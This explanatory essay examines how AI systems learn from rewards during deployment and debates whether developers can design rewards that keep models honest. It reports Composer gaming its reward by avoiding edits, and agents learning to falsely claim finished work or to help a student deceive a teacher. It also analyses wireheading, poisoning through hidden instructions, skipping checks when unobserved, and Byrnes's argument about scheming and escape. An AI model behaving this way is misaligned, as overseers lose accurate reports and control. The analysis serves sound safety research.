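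In the other case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit looked risky, because part of its reward depended on its edits and it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Asking is often sensible, but the incentive remained however rarely Composer edited. Staff noticed the decline in edits through monitoring and changed the reward; otherwise the editing rate would have fallen steeply. In Jain's example, Tab earns 0 for silence because silence is sometimes the right choice, but a similar exemption in Composer's reward encouraged it to avoid work.

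Jackson and colleagues accept that gaming is a bigger risk when a model trains on live use, because the model can exploit a flaw anywhere in the system that collects data and calculates rewards. They also argue that gaming is harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, but real users have work to finish and will complain, so each attempt at gaming exposes a flaw in the system.

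That is a good argument about failures that users can see. Broken commands and endless questions annoy people, and both showed up in Cursor's data. The argument is much weaker for false claims that a task is finished, because users who accept such a claim have not noticed anything wrong. Jackson and colleagues do say their argument depends on the reward capturing what users truly want. Their test suites are not a complete safeguard either, because a model that behaves differently when it recognises an artificial environment, as Cassano says can happen, may also behave differently in a test.

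### Learning from what the user says next

Few conversations end with the user pressing a key for yes or no. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gets its reward from whatever follows each action an agent takes, such as a reply, an error message or a test result. The researchers designed it for OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on a person's own computer, and for agents that operate other software.

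A second model reads the agent's action and what came next, then scores the action +1, −1 or 0. If it scores the same action several times, the majority score counts. If the user replies "That worked", the action would get +1, while if the user has to repeat the request, it would probably get −1. The agent's weights change while it continues to serve users. Turns in which the agent organises its memory produce no training data, so this system does not directly score the agent's notes.

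The judge also turns a user's corrections, such as "you should have checked the file first", into short hints. The system adds the hint to the original prompt and calculates how likely each token of the agent's reply would have been. It then adjusts the weights so that, without the hint, the agent responds more as it would with it. What the model learns in context can therefore change its weights, which doesn't happen in ordinary chatbots.

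Wang and colleagues cap this signal. For each token, they take the logarithm of its probability with the hint and subtract the logarithm of its probability without it. If the hint raises a token's probability from 10 to 20 per cent, the difference is about 0.7. If it raises it from 0.1 to 50 per cent, the difference is about 6.2, which the system cuts to 1 in the OpenClaw experiments. In a separate test with tools, a similar cap kept replies from growing out of control. By the end of training, the length limit was cutting off half of the replies without the cap and a fifth with it. Many capped steps can still add up to a large change, so the cap does not by itself make this a bounded update.

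The team tested the method on simulated users played by a language model. A student wanted homework answers that did not look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed marking, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The users did not state these preferences in their opening messages. The tasks were school mathematics problems, and a small model with 4 billion parameters served as both agent and judge. Training counted as successful when the agent's first reply satisfied the user in three sessions in a row.

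With weight updates, this took an average of 10.3 sessions over five trials when the three users shared one model. Two systems that stored memories without changing the weights took 14.5 and 14.9. But when each user had a separate model, weight updates took 15.0 sessions and both memory systems took 15.1. For the student alone, weight updates took 19.2 sessions and the better memory system took 13.4. So the experiment is stronger evidence for shared training than for changing the weights for one person. The preferences were also shallow. The researchers counted marking as detailed if it reached 100 tokens, and recognised friendliness by phrases such as "well done!"

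Frequent scores helped with longer tasks too. Wang and colleagues trained some agents on the final result alone and others on the final result plus the judge's score for each step. Adding the step scores raised performance from 0.19 to 0.25 for an agent that called tools, and from 0.31 to 0.33 for one that operated a screen.

### How common is training on the job?

Such training is still unusual among the largest general-purpose models, whose developers were freezing the weights at release as of early 2026, according to Transformer. Jain also called Cursor's approach unusual, because most other companies trained on fixed datasets or paid people to label data, then released a new model every few months.

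Reinforcement learning on the job is better established in coding tools. *RL in Real Life*, an essay from the investment firm Greylock, lists two makers of coding software, Cursor and Cognition, as early adopters. Even at Cursor, though, live training adds to a much larger amount of work done before release. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2.

Several start-ups now offer to do the same for other industries. One of them, Trajectory, adapts open-source models for individual companies and periodically retrains them to correct failures that occur in use, according to Infobae's *La nueva apuesta de exinvestigadores de Apple y Google* (2026). Its early clients included Decagon, which makes customer service assistants, and Harvey, which makes software for lawyers. UA.News' *Trajectory startup raises $45M in Series A round* reports that investors later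 valued the 18-person company at $300 million, and names Thinking Machines Lab, Applied Compute and Prime Intellect as competitors. These reports show that companies want such training, but not how many deployed systems learn this way or how well it works. Infobae also points out that success is harder to measure in most fields than in programming.

### Who sets the reward?

An animal's genome specifies both what counts as good and the sensors that detect it, such as the taste receptors that respond to sugar. When an AI system is trained on the job, a developer writes the rule for what counts as good, but the sensor is usually a person with their own aims, and a third party may decide what the work is for.

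| System | Who writes the rule | Whose reactions supply the score | Whose task defines success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tab | Cursor | Programmers who accept or reject suggestions | The programmer or their employer |
| Wang and colleagues' assistant | The researchers, through the judge's instructions | The user, as the judge interprets their reply | The user |
| Decagon's assistants | Trajectory and its client | Customers, and the staff who take over their cases | The business that runs the service |

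In the example of the unfinished task, these roles conflict. The developer intended to reward good work, but the rule gives 1 point for acceptance. Users determine the acceptance rates of 0.7 and 0.6, and the employer ends up with unfinished work. If users checked more carefully and accepted false claims only 50 per cent of the time, the slope would change sign without any change to the developer's code. After 100 updates, the chance of a false claim would then be about 13 per cent instead of 87.

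A developer's neutral rule can also produce a harmful result because of what the user wants. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the judge scored how satisfied the user seemed, and the user, a student, was satisfied by homework that hid its origin. The reward worked as designed, but it rewarded the agent for helping to deceive a teacher, who was not part of the conversation.

A reward rule shaped by the employer's wishes can fail in a different way. Trajectory takes cases in which Decagon's assistant had to transfer a customer to a human and retrains the model to reduce similar failures. That is reasonable if the assistant learns to solve the customer's problem. But if the reward counted every transfer as a failure, the assistant could also improve its score by discouraging customers from asking for a person. Infobae does not report that this happened, and a developer could guard against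 it by checking whether the customer's problem was solved.

Michael Elabd, a co-founder of Trajectory, argues that human involvement makes this approach safer than AI systems that improve themselves without people. His company lets lawyers, doctors and other specialists define good performance. Specialists can spot mistakes that ordinary users would miss, but the protection covers only what they decide to measure, and Elabd is describing his own product. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher quoted in Transformer, worries more about the companies. He says he would welcome continual learning if not for their misaligned incentives, and warns that a fast, personalised feedback loop to a company's AI system opens the way to dystopian outcomes. Transformer cites social media algorithms, which adapt to users' interests in real time, as an existing example of systems that keep learning.

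### A training phase without curated data

In *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, Subramani, Arike and colleagues argue that learning from use is effectively another phase of training, with the new objective of doing well at whatever job the agent has. Before release, developers can choose the training tasks, remove those that reward bad behaviour, and add enough examples of good conduct to balance the rest. During deployment, customers supply the tasks, and by default nobody screens them for whether they will teach the agent the aims its developers intended.

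If an agent gets most of its training this way, it will tend to become the kind of agent that scores well at its job. Subramani and colleagues compare this to how jobs change people. Someone whose employer rewards billable hours may become less honest about how they spend their time, and someone who works in sales or negotiation often gets better at manipulation. Subramani and colleagues also cite Wang and colleagues' homework assistant as arguably an early case of an agent learning from a bad incentive. Jobs that last for weeks might also shape an agent, because they would reward it for planning towards distant results.

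The comparison with people supports the claim that incentives shape conduct, but it does not show how much. A salesperson's innate social feelings and life outside work may limit this effect. For an AI agent, any such limits would have to come from earlier training, which further updates can weaken, or from rewards that its developers add.

Learning during this phase is uncurated by default, but developers can change that with some effort. Cursor decided which reactions count, and it changed the reward when Composer exploited it. Subramani and colleagues suggest that a developer could adapt Cursor's procedure by giving the model a little training in good character each day before releasing the new version. Frequent updates could even help, because a developer could quickly retrain an agent after seeing it misbehave in an unfamiliar situation. Jackson and colleagues describe checks for loss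 of ability before each release but don't mention checks for changes in honesty.

At present, safety training and testing come after nearly all of a model's other training. A model whose weights update in use keeps learning from the customer's data after those steps. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has warned that earlier safety tests "may not be valid anymore" for such a model, Transformer reports.

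### Do rewarded shortcuts spread to other behaviour?

If an agent learns to claim that unfinished work is finished, the habit might stay limited to progress reports, or the agent might become less honest in general. Cursor's account doesn't settle this, because Jackson and colleagues describe how they stopped two shortcuts but not whether either one affected the agent's other behavior.

Both outcomes are mathematically possible. An update makes the rewarded action more likely by changing weights that the model also uses elsewhere. Pope expects this to affect mainly similar actions in similar situations, but what a neural network treats as similar depends on what it has already learned. If it represents the false claim mostly as a way to end a report, the damage may stay local, but if it represents the claim as something a dishonest assistant would do, the update could make other dishonest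 acts more likely.

The experiments in which retraining on insecure code led to wider misbehaviour favour the second possibility in at least some cases. They are only indirect evidence about learning on the job, because the researchers chose the bad examples, whereas a live product would mix occasional rewarded shortcuts with a lot of ordinary work. Subramani and colleagues point out that this kind of spread has many unexpected triggers, and they also mention subliminal learning, in which a model picks up traits from another model's output through data that seems unrelated to them. If either effect occurs in live training, removing obviously harmful examples won't be enough to prevent it.

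Wang and colleagues' results show a more ordinary kind of transfer. Their agent learned faster when all three users trained the same model, and they suggest that the three aims were linked. Part of the improvement may have come from more frequent updates, since the system updated the weights after every 16 examples and three users produce examples faster than one. Either way, a change made in response to one person's reactions immediately became part of the model that the others used. Wang and colleagues warn that misleading corrections or malicious instructions could poison such a model and that its weights might hold private information, and they call for stronger filtering of the training data.

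### How this loop compares with innate reward

On-the-job reinforcement learning comes closer to innate reward circuitry than context, memory or frozen weights do. Developers write the scoring rule before the system starts to learn from users, though they may revise it within days if the model finds a loophole, whereas an animal's innate reward circuitry changes only as its species evolves. Developers have less control over the sensor, which in this case is the users' responses, because they cannot specify in advance how careful, honest or well informed each user will be.

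The reward also follows experience fairly quickly. Wang and colleagues' judge can score an action as soon as the next message arrives, and Composer usually gets a reaction within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect the delay to grow as agents take on longer tasks. They expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer, because users will judge a complete result. The weights change after the reward arrives, once the system has collected enough examples for an update.

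Once that update is complete, the change remains even if someone clears the conversation or deletes the agent's notes. Deleting the dishonest supplier's file could stop an agent with frozen weights from reading it again, but it would not undo an update already made after the agent was rewarded for approving the bills.

A model cannot change the scoring rule by thinking about it, but it can influence the people or programs that produce the score, for example by making unfinished work look complete. A commenter on the essay by Subramani and colleagues raised the more direct possibility of wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal. Subramani and colleagues agreed that continual learning makes this more likely, because developers might give the agent that control or the agent might learn enough about the mechanism to take it. They added that a system that learns in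 use doesn't need access to its own reward. Cursor, for example, could keep the reward code out of Composer's reach.

Finally, a company may replace the model while keeping the loop running. Cassano says that Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi 2.5, another developer's openly released model. Cursor may have learned from users' reactions to Composer 1.5 how to write a better reward, but the new model did not start from the old one's weights.

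## What steers weight updates that no outside reward guides?

Composer can learn only if people react to its edits. Other methods change a model's weights without a score from users or from the results of its work. A model can learn to imitate the answers it gives when it has better information, a network can convert text directly into weight changes, or the model can grade its own work. So far, researchers have mostly tested these methods on benchmarks rather than with customers.

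### Imitating a better-informed copy

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, propose a way for a model to keep what it learns from a worked example in its context. Their method, self-distillation fine-tuning, uses one model in two roles. The teacher reads a question x together with an expert's answer c, while the student reads only the question. The student writes a response y, and training adjusts its weights to reduce this quantity:

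average of [log π_student(y | x) − log π_teacher(y | x, c)]

This is a KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. It reaches 0 when student and teacher agree completely. Shenfeld and colleagues show that reducing it amounts to reinforcement learning with an implicit reward:

reward = log π_teacher(y | x, c) − log π_student(y | x)

Suppose the invoice agent files train tickets under "travel" 20 per cent of the time and under "meals" otherwise. With an expert's example in its context, it chooses "travel" 90 per cent of the time. The agent with the example is the teacher, and the agent without it is the student. Choosing "travel" gives the student a reward of log(0.9/0.2), or about 1.5, and choosing "meals" gives it log(0.1/0.8), or about −2.1. Both rewards approach 0 as the student's probabilities approach the teacher's. If the expert had wrongly filed the ticket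 under "meals", the student would learn the mistake, because the reward measures only agreement with the teacher. OpenClaw-RL's hints work in much the same way, but they come from a user's reply.

The team tested the method mainly on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, in two settings. In one, the model learned three skills: answering chemistry questions, choosing the right software tool and reasoning about medical cases. It solved 42 per cent of the tool tasks unaided and all of them with the expert's answer in its context. The researchers read 50 of the teacher's explanations and found valid reasoning in each, so the teacher was not just copying the answer. A model trained on the three skills in turn kept the earlier ones, whereas supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the expert's answers directly, quickly damaged them.

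In the other setting, the model had to learn facts from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, after its original training data ended. Some test questions were indirect, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid that year.

| Method | Fully correct answers | Correct on indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0% | 0% |
| Training on the articles' text | 9% | 7% |
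| Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| No training, but the right article in context | 91% | 100% |

Self-distillation works only as well as the model learns from its context. On the chemistry questions, a version with 3 billion parameters did worse with self-distillation than with supervised fine-tuning, while versions with 7 and 14 billion did better by four and seven points. However, *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) derives little difference between the two methods when a model learns a single task. The stronger case for self-distillation is therefore that it preserves old skills.

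Developers choose the objective, the prompt that creates the teacher and the weights the teacher uses, while the expert's answers determine what the model learns. This setup suited these experiments, but a deployed agent sees plenty of text and few expert answers. When the teacher was given only the article and no worked answer, the share of fully correct answers fell from 89 to 75 per cent. Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from noisy examples and users' conversations to future work.

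They also found that errors could compound. If the teacher always used the student's latest weights, small random changes in the student altered the teacher, whose targets then passed those changes back to the student, and training diverged. A teacher with the original frozen weights was stable but fell behind the student. A running average of the student's weights worked best. Students also picked up habits such as starting an answer with "Based on the text..." when there was no text. The researchers suppressed this by ignoring the first few tokens during training, which they call a heuristic fix. According to *iSDFT* (2026), the original method treats the teacher as the complete target, not just as a guide to the direction of updates. So nothing in the objective keeps the student from learning the teacher's mistakes.

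### Converting text into weights

Self-distillation still needs a round of training for each new body of material. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, do most of that work in advance. They train the network that turns a document into add-on weights, called a hypernetwork, on many documents, with questions about each one. Its output changes the main model as follows:

new weights = W + αBA

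B and A are small matrices that the hypernetwork generates, α is a learned scale, and W stays frozen. Training rewards the hypernetwork when the altered model answers without the document as the original model does with it. In use, the hypernetwork generates the change in less than a second without computing this objective again, whereas ordinary distillation took 40 seconds or more.

On SQuAD, a reading test, a Google model with 2 billion parameters used the altered weights to reach 82.5 per cent of the score it got with the passage in its context. In a simpler test, the hypernetwork stored a four-digit number hidden in a long text. Recall stayed close to perfect for texts of up to 40,000 tokens, although the hypernetwork had trained on texts of at most 256. *Internalizer* (2026) extends the approach to DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. With a new document stored in its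 weights, that model predicted the document's next token correctly 84.9 per cent of the time, about 22 percentage points more often than without it. The test gave the model the correct preceding tokens each time, so the result is better evidence of recall than of useful work.

In this design, developers fix the conversion rule and whoever writes the document supplies the content. The objective does not distinguish facts from instructions. Charakorn and colleagues suggest storing safety instructions this way, which would give developers a convenient way to influence the model. But if the original model would obey an order hidden in a supplier's contract, the objective favours a weight change that makes it obey even when the contract is absent. Charakorn and colleagues also suspect that their hypernetwork assumes later questions will concern the stored document. An agent that had absorbed one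 supplier's contract might then apply its terms to another supplier. Such an error could be amplified only in a loop, for example if the altered model wrote notes that the hypernetwork then converted into more weight changes.

Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, build the learning into the model itself. The researchers, who work at Google, replace a transformer's fixed layers outside attention with a chain of blocks that update at different speeds. After every C tokens, a block changes as follows:

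new weights = old weights − sum over the last C tokens of (learning rate × slope of the error)

If one block updates every 100 tokens (C = 100) and another every 10,000 (C = 10,000), a 10,000-token report changes the first block 100 times and the second once. The fast block adapts quickly, while the slow one can preserve what the fast one overwrites. Behrouz and colleagues argue that knowledge can also pass back from slow blocks to fast ones, so the system rarely loses anything important. A falsehood that had reached the slow blocks would presumably be preserved in the same way.

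For language, the error usually measures how poorly the model predicted the next token, not whether the text is good or bad. If a supplier repeatedly claims that its bills need no checking, learning to predict that claim reduces the error just as learning to predict a true statement would. This does not necessarily make the model act on the claim, but nothing in the objective discourages it from doing so.

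Developers choose the error function and the update speeds, but a more ambitious part of the design gives them less control over the learning rule. *VisionHOPE* (2026) describes separate memories that hold the content, produce the targets for learning, and set how fast the system learns and forgets. All of these memories can change as the system reads, so a bad update could alter how the system makes its next one. When *VisionHOPE* adapted this part of the design to images, unrestricted updates were unstable, and it had to control the size of each step.

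### Rewarding agreement

A model can also produce an explicit reward for itself. In *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had models answer each question 64 times and treated the most common answer as correct. Responses that matched it received a reward of 1, and all others received 0. The models trained on the same questions used to test them, without seeing the correct answers.

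The training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent. On an easier set of problems, the gains were close to those from training on the true answers. A smaller model's average score ended more than 20 points above the initial accuracy of its majority votes, so it did more than learn to reproduce those votes. But the 7-billion-parameter model's score on graduate-level science questions fell from 29.1 to 27.7 per cent, and the smaller model improved least on the hardest of five levels of problems.

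A vote can choose the wrong answer and still give mostly accurate rewards. Suppose the correct answer is 12 and the model responds ten times.

| The ten responses | Winner of the vote | Responses that get the right reward |
|---|---|---|
| Six say 15, three say 12, one says 9 | 15 | 1 |
| Two say 15, one says 12, seven give other wrong answers, all different | 15 | 7 |

In the second row, seven wrong responses correctly get 0 because they differ from the wrong answer that won the vote. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". On AIME, the early votes picked the correct answer only 37 per cent of the time, but 92 per cent of individual rewards were right because the model's mistakes were so scattered.

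In the first row, the model's mistakes agree. The six responses that say 15 all earn 1, and the three correct ones earn nothing. To see how this develops, reduce the case to two answers, with the wrong one at 60 per cent, and suppose it wins every vote. The update rule is the same as for the agent that falsely claimed to have finished its work, but the difference in reward is now 1 instead of 0.1:

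slope = p(1 − p)

With a learning rate of 1, the first update raises the wrong answer's probability from 60 to about 66 per cent, and after ten updates it reaches 89 per cent. A correct answer that started at 60 per cent would rise by the same amount. Agreement rises equally in both cases, so a developer who watched only agreement could not tell them apart. *Co-RL* (2026) proves more generally that, with two answers, voting reinforces whichever one is currently more probable, and that an even split is an unstable balance.

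The penalty for disagreeing with the majority can also grow as the majority gets larger. Zuo and colleagues' main training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation. When six of ten responses agree, each of the other four scores about −1.2. When nine agree, the remaining one scores −3, even if it is right. *JURY-RL* (2026) identifies this as a reason models trained on votes stop exploring alternatives.

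Mistakes can also spread across questions. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) points out that every problem reinforces a habit such as favouring a particular number, while only one problem reinforces the knowledge specific to it. Earlier experiments had shown that the model's own reward can keep rising while its accuracy falls, until in extreme cases the model gives the same answer to every question.

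More votes would not solve this. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes errors caused by bad luck in a small sample from errors the model would make in most samples, however many it drew. Its method makes training more cautious when bad luck could have decided the vote. The researchers conclude that nobody can generally identify the second kind of error without outside supervision.

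Researchers disagree about how often that matters. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines whole batches of questions to explain why training on votes can closely follow training on verified answers. Errors in a batch can cancel out unless they point in the same direction. This fits the scattered mistakes Zuo and colleagues describe, but researchers have not settled when training without correct answers works. Many proposed remedies add an outside check. For example, *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tools to check answers so that a popular mistake is less likely to win the vote.

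### Setting its own problems

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) builds in such a check from the start. One model invents programming puzzles and then solves them. Each puzzle consists of a program, an input and an output. The model is given part of the puzzle and has to work out the rest, for example by predicting what the program will print. Ordinary Python software runs the program and checks the answer.

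The model earns 1 for a correct solution. For inventing a puzzle, its reward depends on s, the share of its own attempts that succeed:

reward for the puzzle = 1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1

A puzzle the model solves once in eight attempts receives a reward of 0.875, and one it solves half the time receives 0.5. Puzzles it always or never solves receive no reward, because the model would learn little from them. This training started from a single trivial program and raised the average mathematics score of a 7-billion-parameter coding model from 23.9 to 39.1 per cent, although none of the puzzles were mathematics problems written by people.

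Here the developers fix the two reward formulas and the checker, and the model decides what to practise. A false belief about what a program prints can't reinforce itself, because Python's output will contradict it however often the model repeats it. A narrow taste in puzzles could reinforce itself, because the model sees some of its earlier puzzles when it invents new ones, although the researchers ask for variety. The rewards also cover only a small part of behaviour, since Python checks the model's answers but not the rest of what it writes. A version based on Llama-3.1-8B occasionally wrote reasoning that worried the researchers, who called it an "uh-oh moment" and recommended more work on safety.

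### Signals tied to the body and signals tied to nothing

Pain and taste respond to events in the body. These signals can mislead, as taste did when mice first ate the artificially sweetened gel, but the lack of calories then corrected the error regardless of what the mice had come to expect.

In majority voting, the learner's own answers determine the reward, so a mistake that most of them share can keep earning a reward of 1 indefinitely.

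The other methods fall between these two cases. Self-distillation is tied to the world only as far as the expert's answers are, and converted documents are tied to it only as far as their authors are honest and well informed. *Absolute Zero* is firmly tied to something outside the model, but only for questions that a computer can check.

Most office work has no such checker. Suppose ten runs of the invoice agent vote on whether to approve a bill, and all ten have read the dishonest supplier's file. Their agreement adds very little evidence, because the same file misled them all. A delivery record could show that the goods never arrived, but it would affect what the agent learns only if a developer had made it part of the reward.

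## Can developers design rewards better than evolution did?

A developer could add the delivery record to the invoice agent's reward with a few lines of code, whereas evolution took many generations to give animals a comparable check on sweetness. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, another AI researcher, based an optimistic argument on such differences in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 per cent. Belrose later explained that this figure excludes deliberate misuse.

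### Direct access to the network

Belrose and Pope compare training an AI system with raising a child, in passages that Byrnes quotes in his reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023). Parents can't adjust the connections in a child's brain, so they set an example and hand out rewards and punishments, which work only because they appeal to drives the child was born with. Belrose and Pope find it striking that such crude methods lead most people to take on the values of their culture and treat others reasonably well. Developers have more direct methods, and Belrose and Pope write that "when it comes to AIs, we are the innate reward system." Developers choose what a model reads in training, decide which actions earn reward and calculate how every weight should change.

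They also call AI systems "white boxes". Belrose took the term from computer security, where it describes a program whose source code the analyst can see. *Arguments for optimism on AI Alignment*, a post whose author no longer endorses that version, collects her explanations. She argues that developers can observe and change everything inside a network, which nobody can do with a person or an animal. Developers don't need to know which changes to make, because gradient descent finds them.

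Developers can work out how to improve a network far more efficiently than by trial and error. Suppose a network has a billion weights and a developer wants to know how a small change to each one would affect a score. Changing them one at a time would take a billion tests. The standard method, backpropagation, calculates all billion effects with about as much computation as running the network three times. Natural selection works with far less information, since it depends only on how many descendants each genome's carrier left. Belrose said she would worry much more if developers had to evolve their systems in a simulation.

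Byrnes and Belrose agree that developers can read and adjust every weight in a neural network but usually can't say what a given weight is for. Byrnes thought "white box" was the wrong name for such a network. He described it as "a black box with a button on the front panel", where pressing the button runs gradient descent. Aeroplane designers can probably work out fairly quickly why a plane tends to pitch left in thin air, but a satisfying explanation of why a language model answers "apple" and not "banana" might take decades.

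Gradient descent is very good at raising whatever the score measures, but the developer still has to choose the score. Belrose and Pope think gradient descent also removes hidden dangers, so that if an AI system were secretly planning to kill people, training would dismantle the circuitry behind the plan and reuse it for something that improves performance.

That depends on whether the plan affects the score during training. Imagine a network whose output has two parts:

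output = ordinary answer + w × u

Here u is 1 when the network's input suggests that nobody is checking, and 0 otherwise. The weight w controls how differently it behaves in that case. The slope of the error with respect to w is:

slope for w = (slope for the output) × u

If u is 0 in every training example, the slope for w is always 0, so training doesn't change w. In real networks, training can still change such a weight, because circuits share weights and many training methods slowly shrink weights that do nothing useful. Belrose and Pope's argument is therefore fairly good for an elaborate plot that takes up capacity all the time, but poor for a simple disposition that has no effect until a rare situation arises.

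Byrnes's counterexample is a person who has a secret desire for years without acting on it, and whose brain still hasn't erased it after millions of thoughts. He suspects this is because the brain edits desires mainly through prediction errors, like those in the berry example, which he considers a much cruder method than gradient descent. Belrose asked why anyone would expect the human reward system to overwrite every secret desire.

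### Who deserves the credit for decent people?

Byrnes argues that the comparison with child-rearing mixes up two stories. In one, parents and society shape children into kind adults through rewards, punishments and control over their experiences. In the other, children have innate drives that make them want to fit in, imitate people they admire and care about others. He leans towards the second. He thinks crediting parents for their children's kindness is almost as odd as crediting them for their children's four-chambered hearts, although he accepts that neglect, isolation or lead poisoning can do great damage.

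Evolution's example can also support the optimists' case. *Arguments for optimism on AI Alignment* points out that almost everyone has empathy for friends, parental instincts and a desire for revenge, and treats this as proof that an innate reward system can instil values very reliably. If evolution managed that without foresight and with crude circuits, developers who can adjust every weight ought to do better. In *The conscience of AI*, an undated Oregon State University profile, Pope says that AI is "ultimately a lot easier to control than people are" and worries more about censorship and the concentration of power.

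Byrnes agrees that the drives are reliable but points out that nobody knows what they are. He estimates that the part relevant to AI safety, which includes compassion, would probably take hundreds of lines of pseudocode, an informal outline of a program. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he places these drives in the Steering Subsystem and treats how they work as the main open problem.

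The isolation and reunion neurons that Liu and colleagues found in mice explain why a mouse seeks company after days alone and how soft touch satisfies that need. But wanting company is different from caring how the companion feels, because a reward for being touched would work just as well if the other mouse were miserable.

According to Byrnes, developers who don't understand human drives can't copy them by training on people's ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method for chatbots, people rate a model's answers, a second network learns to predict the ratings, and its predictions serve as the reward. Byrnes argues that this second network approximates what adults prefer, not the drives that helped to form those preferences. In his example, laughter, the innate drive involves hormone levels and little-studied signals in the hypothalamus, if his theory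 is right. An adult's sense of humour took decades to develop from there. Ratings of jokes capture that sense of humour but reveal almost nothing about the drive.

This may not matter if developers want AI systems to learn adult preferences, and Byrnes says he might even agree that human feedback captures those well. The remaining question is how a capable learner responds to a score that represents them imperfectly.

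### Rewards that depend only on behaviour

A behaviour-only reward depends on a learner's outward actions and their results, not on its thoughts. Video game scores work this way, and so does RLHF, because the rating network scores only the text the model wrote. Byrnes calls such rewards "behaviorist". In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he argues that with these rewards, punishing a learner for lying is no different from punishing it for getting caught.

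The invoice agent can illustrate this. Suppose it earns 1 point by skipping the check on a bill when nobody notices, loses 9 points when somebody does, and earns 0 for doing the check. If q is the chance that someone notices, the expected reward for skipping is:

(1 − q) − 9q = 1 − 10q

Skipping a check raises the agent's expected score whenever q, the chance that the client notices, is below 10 per cent. Suppose 80 of 100 bills go to careful clients who notice half the time, and 20 go to a client who notices 2 per cent of the time. An agent that never skips a check scores 0, one that always skips scores about −304, and one that skips only for the inattentive client scores 16. Training therefore favours the agent that skips only for the inattentive client.

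Raising the penalty to 99 points would make skipping unprofitable for all 100 bills. But the higher penalty would only lower the threshold from 10 to 1 per cent, and an agent that later found a client who almost never looked could start skipping checks again. To learn the selective policy, the agent would need to tell the clients apart and skip a few checks by chance, neither of which is difficult. Byrnes notes that existing game-playing programs can learn that Pac-Man should avoid ghosts except when they turn blue.

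Byrnes goes much further, arguing that a capable learner might realise that a secret copy of itself, free on the internet, could help it to win games, write better papers or obtain almost anything else its training had rewarded. It would then have a reason to seem obedient while it looked for a chance to escape. He calls this scheming, even if the learner never gets that chance. He admits that the argument is "not airtight", since reinforcement learning rarely finds the best possible strategy.

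Developers could respond by setting up fake chances to break the rules and punishing the system whenever it took one. Byrnes recommends this as a check but doubts that it would change the system's motivations. He describes a prisoner who has been caught and harshly punished for several escape attempts. During a riot, the guards are dead, the front door is open and a bus is waiting to take the prisoners abroad. We would expect him to leave, because the punishments taught him which attempts fail but did not make him dislike escaping.

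The prisoner, however, already wanted his freedom when he arrived, and punishment didn't precisely edit the neurons behind that wish. Training on a caught attempt does change the weights that produced it, whatever the system might conclude about traps. If the system can't yet tell traps from real chances, the same update should make it less likely to take either. Pope's view that training mainly affects similar actions in similar situations supports this reply. Byrnes's view is more plausible once a system can recognise a trap, because traps and real chances are then no longer similar situations for it.

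Better supervision would also help, because AI assistants that improved along with the system in training could catch more of its misconduct. Byrnes concedes that this might keep the system from drifting very far. After a critical comment, he also played down his claim that a system can move gradually from small faults, such as flattery, to outright scheming. He still expects imperfect assistants to produce a system that wants to avoid being caught, and he adds that assistants trained the same way would have the same problem.

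### Rewards for thoughts

Byrnes proposes that human social rewards respond to thoughts as well as acts, which would help explain why people sometimes return a lost wallet when nobody is looking. In *Reward Function Design*, he gives the example of someone who realises, an hour after a confusing conversation, that an important person was complimenting them. They feel good as soon as they have the thought, although nothing else has happened.

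Byrnes explains the mechanism with a spider. A hardwired circuit can detect a large spider in view but not one hidden behind the sofa, which is also dangerous. If only the sight of the spider were unpleasant, a person would soon learn to stop the feeling by closing their eyes. Byrnes thinks the brain avoids this by learning to predict its own innate reactions and letting those predictions trigger real reward signals. Thinking about the hidden spider then feels bad for as long as the person believes it is there.

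The belief that a friend is suffering can hurt even when the friend is far away. Byrnes calls this Sympathy Reward. He also describes an Approval Reward, which people get when someone they admire thinks well of them and, more faintly, when they imagine it. He wouldn't be surprised if some people thought about how they look to others 10,000 times a day. We sometimes call the small rewards that follow pride. These rewards can support honesty when nobody is watching, but a teenager also gets them for mocking someone's unfashionable jeans.

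Byrnes tests the idea with a thought experiment about an all-powerful being called Omega. On the first day, Omega offers to prevent 100,000 people from contracting HIV if Byrnes presses a button that will put a slightly annoying speck of dust in a distant alien's eye. He presses it. The deals get worse each day, until Omega offers Byrnes's spouse a small bubble tea in exchange for destroying a planet of billions of happy aliens. He refuses, even though nobody would ever find out.

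An AI system with a behaviour-only reward could meet a similar series of offers, starting with trivial violations that nobody notices. Each violation that is rewarded makes the next more likely. The person in Omega's story doesn't escalate in this way. Byrnes begins his explanation by pointing out that pressing the button was never really free of personal consequences. On his theory of sympathy, merely knowing about the aliens' deaths would be unpleasant, even if nobody else discovered the act.

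In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes connects Approval Reward with the common feeling that kindness is natural and that treating people as mere resources is a strange exception. If he is right, that feeling is a poor guide to machines that lack the reward. But his account of the circuits is still a sketch, and ordinary learning could explain some of the same behaviour. For example, a child who is caught lying often enough may develop a general habit of honesty that lasts even when nobody could catch them.

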